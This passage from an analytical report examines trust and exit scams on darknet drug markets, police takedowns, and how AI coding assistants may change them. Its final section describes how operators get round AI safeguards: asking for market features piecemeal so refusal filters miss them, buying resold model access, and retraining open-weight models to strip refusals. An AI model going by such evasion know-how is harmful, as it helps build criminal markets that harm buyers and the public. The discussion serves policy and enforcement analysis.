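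A scammer who only wants passwords needs little more than a copy of the login page, so AI saves almost no work. It could help more with fake markets that have working listings, balances and a support desk. Fares notes that shared technical infrastructure already lets people clone and relaunch markets quickly, and the fake Archetyp appeared within 48 hours.

Better software could also help users spot a copied site. *Protecting Onion Service Users Against Phishing* (2024) reviewed the defences Tor sites use and found that none met its security and privacy requirements. It favours turning the code that identifies a site into an image that users would learn to recognise. This would not require major changes to both sites and browsers, but users would have to check the image every time.

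### Fake praise and leaky sites

Fake reviews are another old trick that AI could improve. Arps and Christin (2020), in *Open Market or Ghost Town?*, found a likely case on OpenBazaar, a marketplace with no central server. One seller appeared to account for 60% of all sales, including three sales of a kilogram of cocaine at more than $36,000 each. The reviews looked suspicious because they were posted close together and said little about such expensive goods. A language model could write more convincing ones, and forum members already use chatbots to produce text in bulk.

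Regular buyers would lose little from this, since most of them rely on their own experience with a few sellers. Honest new sellers would lose more, because buyers would have less reason to trust real reviews if anyone could produce plausible fake ones.

Insecure sites could have a similar effect. Jerry's Store exposed its records through an error in AI-written code, and buyers can't inspect a new market's code for such errors before they deposit money. Suppose one new market in ten loses its users' money through theft or bad code. A buyer who deposits $200 then has an expected loss of $20. If cheap code raises the share to three in ten, the expected loss rises to $60, and even a well-built honest market has to offer something worth $60 to attract that buyer.

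### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can discard a bad name and take a new one. In each round of the game, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

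When players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain because others can punish a cheater in the next round. But if they can freely take new names, a cheater can return as a newcomer, and cheating is profitable every time if everyone treats newcomers well.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In Friedman and Resnick's model, this means that established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers accept it. A player who cheats outside this arrangement gains 1 but then loses at least that much by starting again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds to sustain cooperation.

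The loss falls on honest newcomers. If a share α of players leaves each round, the group loses α/(2 − α) of the benefit of full cooperation. That is about 5% when a tenth of players leave each round and 14% when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. If the group instead trusted all newcomers and stopped cooperating whenever anyone cheated, one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

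Sellers on criminal forums pay dues in a milder form. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studied sellers on the forum exploit.in who charge to hide malware from antivirus software. New sellers offered discounts to their first customers and free work in return for public reviews, and buyers openly refused sellers who had no reputation. *Dealing with Uncertainty* measured price cuts among sellers who moved to Agora, which are the same kind of dues. Markets also pay dues when they waive joining fees for established sellers.

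An entry fee can replace dues, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to pay it again. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. The cost of building a market works somewhat like an entry fee for operators, although nobody collects it. If AI lowers that cost, users have to rely more on distrust to discourage operators from stealing and starting again.

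Friedman and Resnick's solution is an intermediary that issues each person only one name. Encryption can hide which name belongs to whom, but the intermediary still has to know who applied, so few drug sellers would register.

The comparison with markets is loose because users don't meet operators at random. They discuss sites on forums before choosing one, so they may recognize a returning thief more often than players in the game would.

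### Stealing and starting again

The basic condition for an operator to stay honest compares future commission, cV/q, with the money in escrow, E. An operator who can start again after an exit scam has more to gain from stealing. Let W be the value of a new market under another name and K the cost of building it. Staying honest pays as long as

cV/q > E + (W − K)

The last term counts as zero if K is larger than W, because nobody has to start again. In the invented example, future commission is worth $2.5 million and escrow holds $2 million.

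| Value of a new market | Cost to build it | Gain from leaving | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restart possible | None | $2 million | Staying |
| $1 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | Staying |
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $2.9 million | Leaving |
| $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $2.4 million | Staying |

In the third row, cheaper building leads an honest operator to steal. In the fourth, users' distrust reverses this by making a new market worth less. Suppose the new market would eventually earn $50,000 a week, as the old one did, and faces a 2% chance of closing each week. If users stay away for the first 45 weeks, its chance of lasting that long is 0.98^45, or 40%, and it is worth about $1 million at the start. If building cost nothing, users would have to stay away for about 80 weeks, longer than the average market lasts, to make stealing no better than staying.

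The building costs in the table are probably far too high. A market's software might cost $10,000 from a hired developer, or $400 with an AI assistant. At either price, the operator in the example would do better by leaving, and AI would add only $9,600 to a gain of almost $3 million. The founders' time could matter more. Empire's two founders took about six months to build the market, and if each could have earned $20,000 a month elsewhere, that time was worth $240,000. Saving most of that could change a close decision, but I don't expect many decisions to be that close.

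Arrest risk lowers W, because a second market gives police more time and more evidence. It also makes staying on the first market less attractive, because each extra week there gives police more of both.

An honest operator may also be able to restart, as White House Market's team did with DrugHub. Suppose an operator who stays honest has a 50% chance of remaining free after a takedown, and could then open a market worth $1.2 million because users respect the old name. If building costs $0.6 million, this chance adds $0.3 million to the value of staying, making it $2.8 million, compared with $2.4 million for leaving. If building costs $0.1 million, staying is worth $3.05 million and leaving $2.9 million. Staying is still worth more, but the margin shrinks from $0.4 million to $0.15 million. Cheaper code helps the thief more in this example because the thief can always restart, while the honest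 operator may be in prison.

Cryptocurrency tokens give some idea of what can happen when starting again costs almost nothing. In a token exit scam, the creators attract buyers and then take their money. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) reports figures that imply about 294,000 tokens fit this pattern on two blockchains, Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Many copied the names of better-known cryptocurrencies, and 1,023 on BNB Smart Chain were called "Pornhub". But token buyers are often gambling on a quick rise in price and may not care about the creator's track record. Drug buyers have more reason to check, because they want a parcel to arrive.

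There is no comparable count of market operators who stole and reopened. The nearest evidence is the low-effort Western markets that TRM Labs saw opening in 2024, before coding agents were common.

### Payments that need two signatures

Code can also reduce the amount an operator could steal. Multisignature escrow keeps each payment at an address on the blockchain instead of in the market's own wallet, and any two of the buyer, seller and market can release it with their keys. *Updating Escrow* (Horton-Eddison, 2017) describes a version in which the buyer and seller each add a refundable deposit, so that both have something to lose. If the parcel arrives, the buyer and seller sign. If one of them refuses, the market decides the dispute by signing with the other.

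Police who seize the server can't take money held in multisignature escrow, and the operator can't take it alone. In the invented example with a $0.1 million building cost, the operator no longer gains by leaving with the escrow they control once it falls below $1.6 million. Moving a little over a fifth of payments to multisignature escrow would bring it below that level.

With multisignature escrow, users still have to trust the market to settle disputes fairly. An operator who secretly runs a seller account could hold two of the three keys. The escrow also does nothing about poor-quality drugs or order records that the police might seize.

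Interest in decentralised escrow grew after users lost money. In *Hard Interventions and Innovation in Crypto-Drug Markets*, Horton-Eddison and Di Cristofaro (2017) analysed more than 70,000 mentions of escrow on the forums of Silk Road and Silk Road 2.0. Users rarely discussed decentralised escrow before the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, although a working version had been available since August. The researchers counted 75 mentions in the four months after the seizure and 206 in the eight months after the theft at Silk Road 2.0, or about 19 and 26 a month. Interest might have grown anyway because the technology was new, and forum posts don't show how many people used it.

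By July 2017, four of the five most popular markets offered multisignature escrow, but markets were still holding users' money when Empire closed in 2020 and Abacus in 2025. Horton-Eddison had predicted that the older form of escrow, in which the market holds the money, would soon be obsolete.

Horton-Eddison thought the main drawback was that users had to understand a complicated process without a simple graphical interface. AI coding assistants could help with that, so development cost may have been part of the obstacle. The spread of Monero may also have been part of it, because the process he describes relies on a feature of Bitcoin.

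Some users may not want more escrow. Contexts' *are you holding?* summarises a study by Filippo Andrei and colleagues, which covered sales on one drug market between March 2015 and January 2017, as finding that escrow undermined trust. This may be because buyers see escrow as a sign that a seller is unproven, since the best-known sellers can ask for payment in advance. *How and why vendors sell on cryptomarkets* (2020), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, notes that buyers who trust a seller may also leave the market for "direct deals" with no escrow or commission. Eileen Ormsby, who writes about the dark web, has seen the same shift, according to Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals*.

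### A market with no operator

OpenBazaar went further and removed the operator. It began in 2014 as DarkMarket, a response to the closure of Silk Road, but its developers soon turned it into a general marketplace and discouraged illegal trade. Users ran a program that connected their computers directly and stored the listings across them, so there was no central server to seize or central wallet to empty. Buyers could pay the seller directly or use multisignature escrow with a moderator, who usually charged a small fee.

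Buyers still had to trust people. The seller chose which moderators could handle an order. OB1, the company behind the software, owned the built-in search engine and filtered illegal goods out of the results. No administrator could ban a seller for posting fake reviews, so the problem of cheap pseudonyms remained. *The challenge of decentralized marketplaces* (van IJzendoorn, 2017) describes a similar weakness in file-sharing networks, where one person can create many identities that vouch for each other.

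Arps and Christin tracked the network almost daily from June 2018 to September 2019. They saw 6,651 participants in total but only about 80 on a typical day, and more than half appeared for a day or less. Of 1,421 sellers, 167 had a documented sale. Excluding the seller with the suspicious reviews, recorded sales came to about $86,000, or about $200 a day. True sales were higher because reviews were voluntary, but Silk Road had sold around $300,000 a day in 2013.

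More than three quarters of the recorded sales were of drugs, although most listings were for legal goods, so illegal traders were the most likely customers. But the program didn't protect them well. It used Tor only if the user set it up, and 173 of the 980 people who used Tor (18%) also revealed an internet address at some point.

OpenBazaar's developers had plenty of money for code. CoinDesk's *OpenBazaar Co-Founder Explains Why Web 3's Answer to eBay Folded Its Tents* reports that OB1 had nearly used up the $9.25 million it raised from investors when it announced in January 2021 that it would stop supporting OpenBazaar. Brian Hoffman, the co-founder, called the desktop program clunky and unreliable, and said the team should have put more effort into a web or mobile version. Cheaper development might have let the team build both. But he put the most blame on the wider use of Bitcoin as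 an investment, and said the team had tried to "out-engineer" its problems instead of working out who its customers were.

The software was free for criminals because the code was public and anyone could run a search engine that included drugs, as some people did. Development cost therefore doesn't explain why illegal trade stayed so small, though better software might have kept more of the people who tried it. The program had over 250,000 installations, which means many people were at least curious. But with about 80 users online, most people who installed it would have found few sellers and even fewer buyers.

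### One seller, one shop

A seller can also avoid the market operator by opening their own site. Buyers no longer risk a market's exit scam, but they lose its escrow and reviews and have to trust the seller completely. Laferrière and Décary-Hétu (2022), in *Examining the Uncharted Dark Web*, identified 108 such shops, most of them selling drugs, and studied how the sellers tried to appear trustworthy without a market's support.

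AI coding assistants should help most with single-seller shops, because these need little software and no system for holding other people's money. For the same reason, development cost was probably never a large obstacle. Finding customers is harder. One successful seller of psychedelics on OpenBazaar also had their own shop and accounts on several darknet markets, so customers already knew the name. After Hydra closed, the revenue of individual sellers' shops rose, but it fell again once new markets recovered. Buyers seem to use shops as a fallback and return to markets for the wider choice.

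Automated accounts on messaging apps, such as those that took orders for Televend, remove the need for even a website. Buyers then have to trust the seller and depend on an app company that can delete the account. The guarantee markets on Telegram also need little software, but they kept the operator. Their customers, mostly fraudsters, could have traded directly but chose to pay a middleman.

### Which effect is more likely?

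There is good evidence that copies, fake reviews and leaky sites exist, and that multisignature escrow and decentralised markets have failed to replace the operator. Nearly all of it dates from before coding agents spread through criminal forums in early 2026. It is an inference that easier coding will produce many more bad sites and that buyers will respond by waiting longer. The idea that simpler software would persuade buyers to stop relying on operators is also an inference.

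I think AI coding assistance is more likely to weaken trust than to replace it. A scammer can open another fake site without anyone's agreement, while a new payment method works only if buyers, sellers and markets all adopt it. Multisignature escrow was available for more than a decade, yet many buyers and sellers still left their money with market operators. Greater distrust would hurt new markets most and make well-known sellers and older sites more valuable.

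Researchers could test both ideas with payment data. If trust is weakening, markets that open after early 2026 should take longer to attract deposits than earlier ones did. If code is replacing trust, a growing share of market payments should go through multisignature addresses, which researchers can often identify on the Bitcoin ledger. Neither pattern would be visible in Monero payments.

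## Which enforcement methods still work when sites are cheap to rebuild?

AI coding assistance most weakens the oldest police method, which is to seize a market's servers and hope its operators can't replace them. In a hypothetical case where rebuilding the site takes 8 weeks and winning back trade takes 26, an assistant can save at most 8 weeks. If police also scare users into taking 50% longer to return, recovery takes another 13 weeks, and a coding assistant can't shorten that delay.

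Police can go after four things, and large operations usually combine several of them.

| Target | What the other side has to replace | Example | Does cheaper code help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and domains | Hosting, an address, sometimes the software | The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023 | Yes, if the operators have lost their code |
| People | Operators, moderators, large sellers | Operation TorNado, 2025 to 2026 | Only with routine staff work |
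| Money | Deposits, savings, ways to cash out | The seizure of 52 Xinbi wallets in 2026 | A little, because a restart costs less |
| Confidence | Users' belief that nobody is about to rob or arrest them | Hansa in 2017, LockBit in 2024 | No, and more fake sites may make it harder |

### The market that Dutch police ran

Operation Bayonet combined two police operations against darknet markets in the summer of 2017. The FBI led the one against AlphaBay, and the Dutch National High Tech Crime Unit handled Hansa, whose two administrators German police arrested in June. Dutch officers moved Hansa to their own servers and kept running it as the administrators had, including settling disputes. When AlphaBay went offline at the start of July, nobody announced a takedown, and many users assumed an exit scam. Thousands of them a day moved to Hansa. On 20 July the authorities announced both operations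 and closed Hansa, which police had run for about four weeks.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, explain that the agencies planned the AlphaBay and Hansa actions in sequence because they expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa. After an ordinary takedown, such movement lets the trade recover. In slides on the Council of Europe's website, van Wegberg lists displacement as an intended effect of Bayonet, which sets it apart from earlier operations. Such a trap is possible because migrating users tend to choose the same market. ElBahrawy and colleagues later found that two thirds of them did. The approach is still risky, because police have to control the right market before the users arrive. Some of AlphaBay's users went to Dream Market instead.

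While they ran Hansa, Dutch officers recorded messages and the delivery addresses that buyers had not encrypted themselves. They passed more than 10,000 addresses of buyers abroad to Europol. To collect these records, police hosted drug sales for nearly a month, although they banned fentanyl from the site. Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, in *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, ask whether this was legal but leave the answer to the courts. A police force that wants to repeat the operation also has to decide how many sales it will allow, and for how long, to get such records.

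### What sellers did at Dream Market

To see whether Bayonet had changed sellers' behaviour, van Wegberg and Verburgh collected usernames, registration dates and other account data from Dream Market, and looked at how sellers from the closed sites presented themselves there.

Sellers who moved from AlphaBay, Hansa or both at first behaved much as sellers do after any closure. The Next Web (2017), citing the research, reported that 54% of them kept the same username and PGP key. Booij and colleagues cite 40%, probably because the figures cover different groups or dates. The article appeared in August 2017, months before the paper.

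Sellers' behaviour changed once the public knew that police had been running Hansa. Van Wegberg told The Next Web that the difference was striking, with a sudden change in the number of new sellers who had no visible past. Fear would explain this, because a seller who had used Hansa had to assume that police held records under the old name and that keeping it would lead them to the new account.

A new identity is hard to establish, since most sellers who start with no track record fail within months. Police made it dangerous to keep using old names, which pushed some experienced sellers into starting over without a track record. Faster coding does not shorten the time it takes to build one.

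However, this measurement cannot distinguish a seller who changes both name and key from a beginner, so an increase in unknown sellers could also mean that real beginners were arriving to fill the gap. Sellers who gave up, or who moved to private chats with their regular customers, would not appear on Dream Market.

Buyers' reactions are harder to measure. In *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web*, Tavabi, Bartley and colleagues (2019) studied about 482,000 English-language posts on 80 forums from 2016 to mid-September 2017. Activity peaked when AlphaBay and Hansa closed, and peaked on Dream Market's forums a week after Hansa closed. The later peak fits a second wave of people looking for a new site, but it could equally come from people discussing their risk of arrest.

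Operation Bayonet, the best-known sting against darknet markets, took place in 2017 and changed how some sellers identified themselves, but total trade returned to its old level in less than a month. That was faster than after Operation Onymous, which involved no trap. Bayonet may still have kept sales below what they would otherwise have been, but that level can't be observed.

Users' suspicion of police infiltration lasted longer than the slump. In 2019 Dream Market's operators announced that the site would close that April and that a new partner would open a successor. Users could withdraw their coins, so it was not an exit scam. Drink and Drugs News (2019) reported that the orderly closure still did not calm fears that police had infiltrated the site or that any successor would be another Bayonet. Vice described a popular theory on the forums that US agents had been running Dream for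 months. Yet people flocked to the next working site, Wall Street Market, which then probably robbed them in an exit scam before it closed. Users who suspect every site still have to buy somewhere, and they have little basis for choosing one site over another.

### LockBit and the value of a criminal name

LockBit was a ransomware group rather than a market, but it depended on trust much as a market does. It supplied file-locking software to partners called affiliates, who used it to extort companies and shared the ransoms with the group. Affiliates had to believe that the group would protect their identities, and victims had to believe that paying would get their stolen data deleted.

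In Operation Cronos, which Britain's NCA led with the FBI and other forces, police attacked both beliefs. On 20 February 2024 they announced they had taken control of LockBit's systems. They seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also kept the website where LockBit had published victims' files and used its countdown clocks to announce decryption tools and revelations about the group's members. Affiliates who logged in found a message from police, who now had their chats and attack records. The NCA also said LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid.

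LockBit was back online on new servers within five days, about as quickly as the booters. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the man they believed to be its leader and imposed sanctions on him. The NCA said then that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 since February, and that average monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%. It also accused the group of padding its new site with old victims and other gangs' attacks. Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

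Chainalysis used payment data and reached a similar result to the police, who had an interest in describing LockBit as finished. It is less clear which part of the operation did the damage. Sanctions make it illegal for many companies to pay a named person, so some victims may have stopped paying on their lawyers' advice, whatever they thought of LockBit's promises. Sanctions would not work on people buying drugs, who are already breaking the law.

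In May 2025 somebody broke into LockBit's affiliate system and published a database that included negotiations with victims. In September the group announced version 5.0 of its software, and the security company Check Point counted about a dozen organisations that LockBit attacked that month. The name had therefore regained some use 19 months after Cronos, though on a much smaller scale than before.

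Other gangs took in many of the affiliates who left, and companies that track ransomware sites counted more listed victims in 2024 than in 2023. Attacking a gang's reputation can ruin its business but leave its most skilled partners free to work for another gang, as also happens with sellers when a market closes.

### Arresting the customers of closed markets

Operation TorNado led to arrests of sellers and buyers long after their markets had closed. Europol and the US Department of Justice announced the results on 12 November 2026, Europol in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Europol-coordinated global crackdown* and the Department in a statement whose title begins *International Law Enforcement Operation Targeting Opioid and Fentanyl Traffickers on the Dark Web*. *Darknet-Razzia* (Frank, 2026) and *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026) summarise both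 statements.

Police from 14 countries took part. The United States made 132 of the 354 arrests, Britain 59, Hungary 45 and Germany 41, according to King. Some forces relied more on talking to people than on arresting them. Finland arrested one person and questioned 159, Zorz reports, and Montenegrin officers made no arrests but carried out a "knock and talk", a visit to a suspect's home. Worldwide, police seized 209 firearms and more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

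Records from Kingdom Market, Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis and Tor2Door gave investigators leads that rebuilding the sites could not erase. Police had held Kingdom Market's servers for almost three years by the time TorNado ended. After Operation RapTor in 2025, Europol said that a takedown "is the beginning of follow-up investigations", as Security Affairs quotes it. In Operation SpecTor, which led to 288 arrests in 2023, police obtained sellers' lists of buyers, with the personal details of thousands of customers, according to Quartz's *An operation targeting fentanyl trafficking on the dark web*.

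Seizing a server is still useful when it barely interrupts the trade, because it also produces evidence. When markets close sooner, regular buyers have to register with more of them. Of the 21 closures that Wang and colleagues counted between 2019 and 2022, five (24%) were takedowns. If each market a person uses has that chance of ending with police holding its records, somebody who has used five has about a 74% chance of being in at least one seized database. The chance of being caught is much lower, because a username with an encrypted address doesn't identify anyone by itself, and police don't have time to pursue everyone. But sorting large databases is partly programming work, so coding assistants may help investigators too.

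Large sellers face a greater risk of arrest. Archetyp alone had about 3,200 sellers, so even if all 354 people arrested in TorNado had sold there, the operation would have removed only 11% of them. The true share must be well below that, since the 354 include buyers and people from other markets. The effect on supply depends more on which sellers police arrested than on how many. From 2011 to 2015, fifty sellers took 31% of revenue, and removing the equivalent group today would hurt supply far more than removing a few hundred ordinary accounts. Europol's analysts helped national forces identify the most important targets, but the totals don't show how many of those targets police caught.

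### What nobody knows yet about TorNado

The announcement is three weeks old, and no published study has measured its effect on trade. Measuring it will be difficult even with more time, because the arrests took place over 18 months and there is no single date on which to base a before-and-after comparison of sales. Archetyp, Abacus and MGM Grand also closed during that period, which displaced far more customers than 354 arrests could. Europol and the Justice Department have not said how many of those arrested were sellers, or how many were still trading.

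The 354 arrests also include cases that may owe little to seized servers, so the total may overstate what the records of the five closed markets produced. In one of the most serious cases, American prosecutors link a seller called STARLABS to two overdose deaths in Ohio. Smith (2026), in *354 Arrested in Record Dark Web Drug Takedown*, reports that STARLABS operated on DrugHub, which is not one of the five. Another case concerns an Oregon group that allegedly sold through a Telegram channel. The Justice Department notes that all defendants are innocent until proven guilty.

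The $234 million seized is more than three times the 2024 traceable revenue of all darknet markets outside the Russian-language ones, if TRM Labs' figures are right. This suggests that much of the money was savings, income in Monero or the proceeds of other crimes. Losing savings hurts sellers but doesn't necessarily reduce later supply.

Deterrence may be the most important effect and the hardest to see. Someone who bought on Kingdom in 2023 and had a visit from police in 2026 will tell friends, or at least stop buying. Europol doesn't present TorNado as the end of these markets. Lahousse reports its view that markets adapt after each operation and that criminals move quickly to new platforms.

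Arrest also depends on where the suspect is. The US Treasury describes Behrouz Parsarad, an Iranian, as the founder and operator of Nemesis. He was out of reach, so the Treasury sanctioned him as part of RapTor, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency. Sanctions make it risky for exchanges and companies to handle his money, but they do less against someone who can spend cryptocurrency locally or find an exchange that ignores American law.

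### Forums, signatures and hosts

If users can regroup within hours of a takedown, police could focus on what lets them do so. Fares proposes this for the Global Initiative and divides what she calls the "reassembly toolkit" into three parts: the places where people find each other, such as the forum Dread and the messaging tools XMPP and Tox; the PGP-signed proof of identity that sellers use on a new site; and the shared technical infrastructure that lets operators clone and relaunch a market quickly.

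Archetyp is the best case for her argument. The market grew by taking in sellers from markets that had closed, and it asked them to post signed migration messages linking their new accounts to their old ones. Seizing Archetyp's servers did not damage this system, and when the market fell, those sellers used the same messages to move elsewhere.

Police can target a forum's operators and servers, and closing one can hurt its members, as it did the Russian-speaking criminals who used XSS and RAMP. But closing a forum also removes a source of information for police. After Archetyp closed, investigators could follow discussions on Dread, where users shared advice on deleting accounts and tried to work out from a police video which moderators had been arrested. Buyers would also lose a place to warn each other about bad or dangerous drugs. Cheaper code makes a forum easier to replace, but no easier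 to refill with people who know each other.

Messaging tools are a worse target. Police could arrest the people who run a particular XMPP server for criminals, but XMPP is an open standard, so anyone could set up another server. Tox connects its users directly, so it has no central server to seize. Both also have lawful users.

Police can't seize the cryptographic method that sellers use to sign messages, but they can get a seller's private key by arresting the seller, and could then sign messages in the seller's name. A few publicised cases might teach buyers not to rely on a valid signature, as the police takeover of Hansa taught them not to rely on a market's operators. However, police also use these keys to follow sellers from market to market. If police made keys worthless, the best sellers might lose customers, but investigators would lose one of their best ways to connect an old database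 to an active account.

Taking down a common set of market scripts made sense when operators couldn't easily write their own, but it makes much less sense now that an AI assistant can write a replacement. Hosting is a better target, because few companies will knowingly accept an illegal site. Cybercrimeinfo, the Dutch site for which Lahousse writes, describes one host, Virtualine, whose highest-paying customer was a drug market. One arrest there could take several sites offline at once. The effect might not last, because displaced operators can rent elsewhere, usually within days.

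Fares acknowledges that police have already begun to pursue technical providers and payments, and that markets are still adapting faster than the police. Her proposal is better than another round of server seizures, but no one has tried it on a large enough scale to show whether trade recovers more slowly.

### What AI companies can do

AI companies are a new kind of supplier to illicit operators, and they can refuse requests, close accounts or keep records that police can obtain.

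Refusal by AI assistants works best when the request itself looks criminal, but much of an illicit market's software is also used by lawful shops. An operator can ask for listings, balances, reviews and even escrow one at a time without mentioning drugs. Suppose ten million people a year ask an assistant to build an online shop, and 100 of them are building illicit markets. A filter that catches 90% of the illicit projects but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would stop 90 markets and about 100,000 lawful shops. No company would accept that, so it would have to loosen the filter or look for more evidence. Sometimes the chats contain that evidence, as they did when the operators of Jerry's Store used Cursor.

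Safeguards cause some difficulty, as forum members complained, but they often don't block code as ordinary as a web shop's.

Account bans have the same weakness as Telegram's bans, since the user can open another account, and attackers already buy illegally resold access to commercial models. A ban also doesn't affect software the user has already finished or sold. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a seller who had used Claude to write ransomware and offered it on forums, including Dread, for $400 to $1,200. The company said that the seller seemed unable to build the key parts without help, so the ban could cut off future versions.

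Banning founders from AI coding assistants is more useful against markets than it first appears, because a market needs repairs every week and a founder who can't read code relies on the assistant for all of them. Losing it during a denial-of-service attack would be much worse than losing it before the site opened. The founder could then switch to another company's assistant, hire a programmer or use an open model.

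The records that AI companies keep on their users are probably the strongest tool. A ban delays an operator by an afternoon, whereas a payment card, an internet address and six months of conversations about a site's design can identify the person who built it. Police would need a lawful order and would have to know which company to ask, and the company would need to have kept the data. Operators who suspect they could be traced this way may also use a false name or a borrowed account. Keeping all records for longer would help investigators in a few market cases, but that gain would have to be weighed against exposing millions of ordinary users to leaks and searches.

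Open-weight models limit all three controls. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Nobody can then ban the user, the conversations stay on the user's own machine, and the user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The best closed models are stronger, but building a web shop doesn't require them. Attackers in autumn 2026 were already using the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM alongside Claude.

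Some operators will still leave evidence. Large open models need expensive machines, so many people use them through a hosting company, which may hold payment details and logs. Whether police can obtain these records depends on where the company is and whether it keeps them. A careful operator can avoid this by running a smaller model at home, but the code will be weaker and the operator will have more mistakes to find without help.
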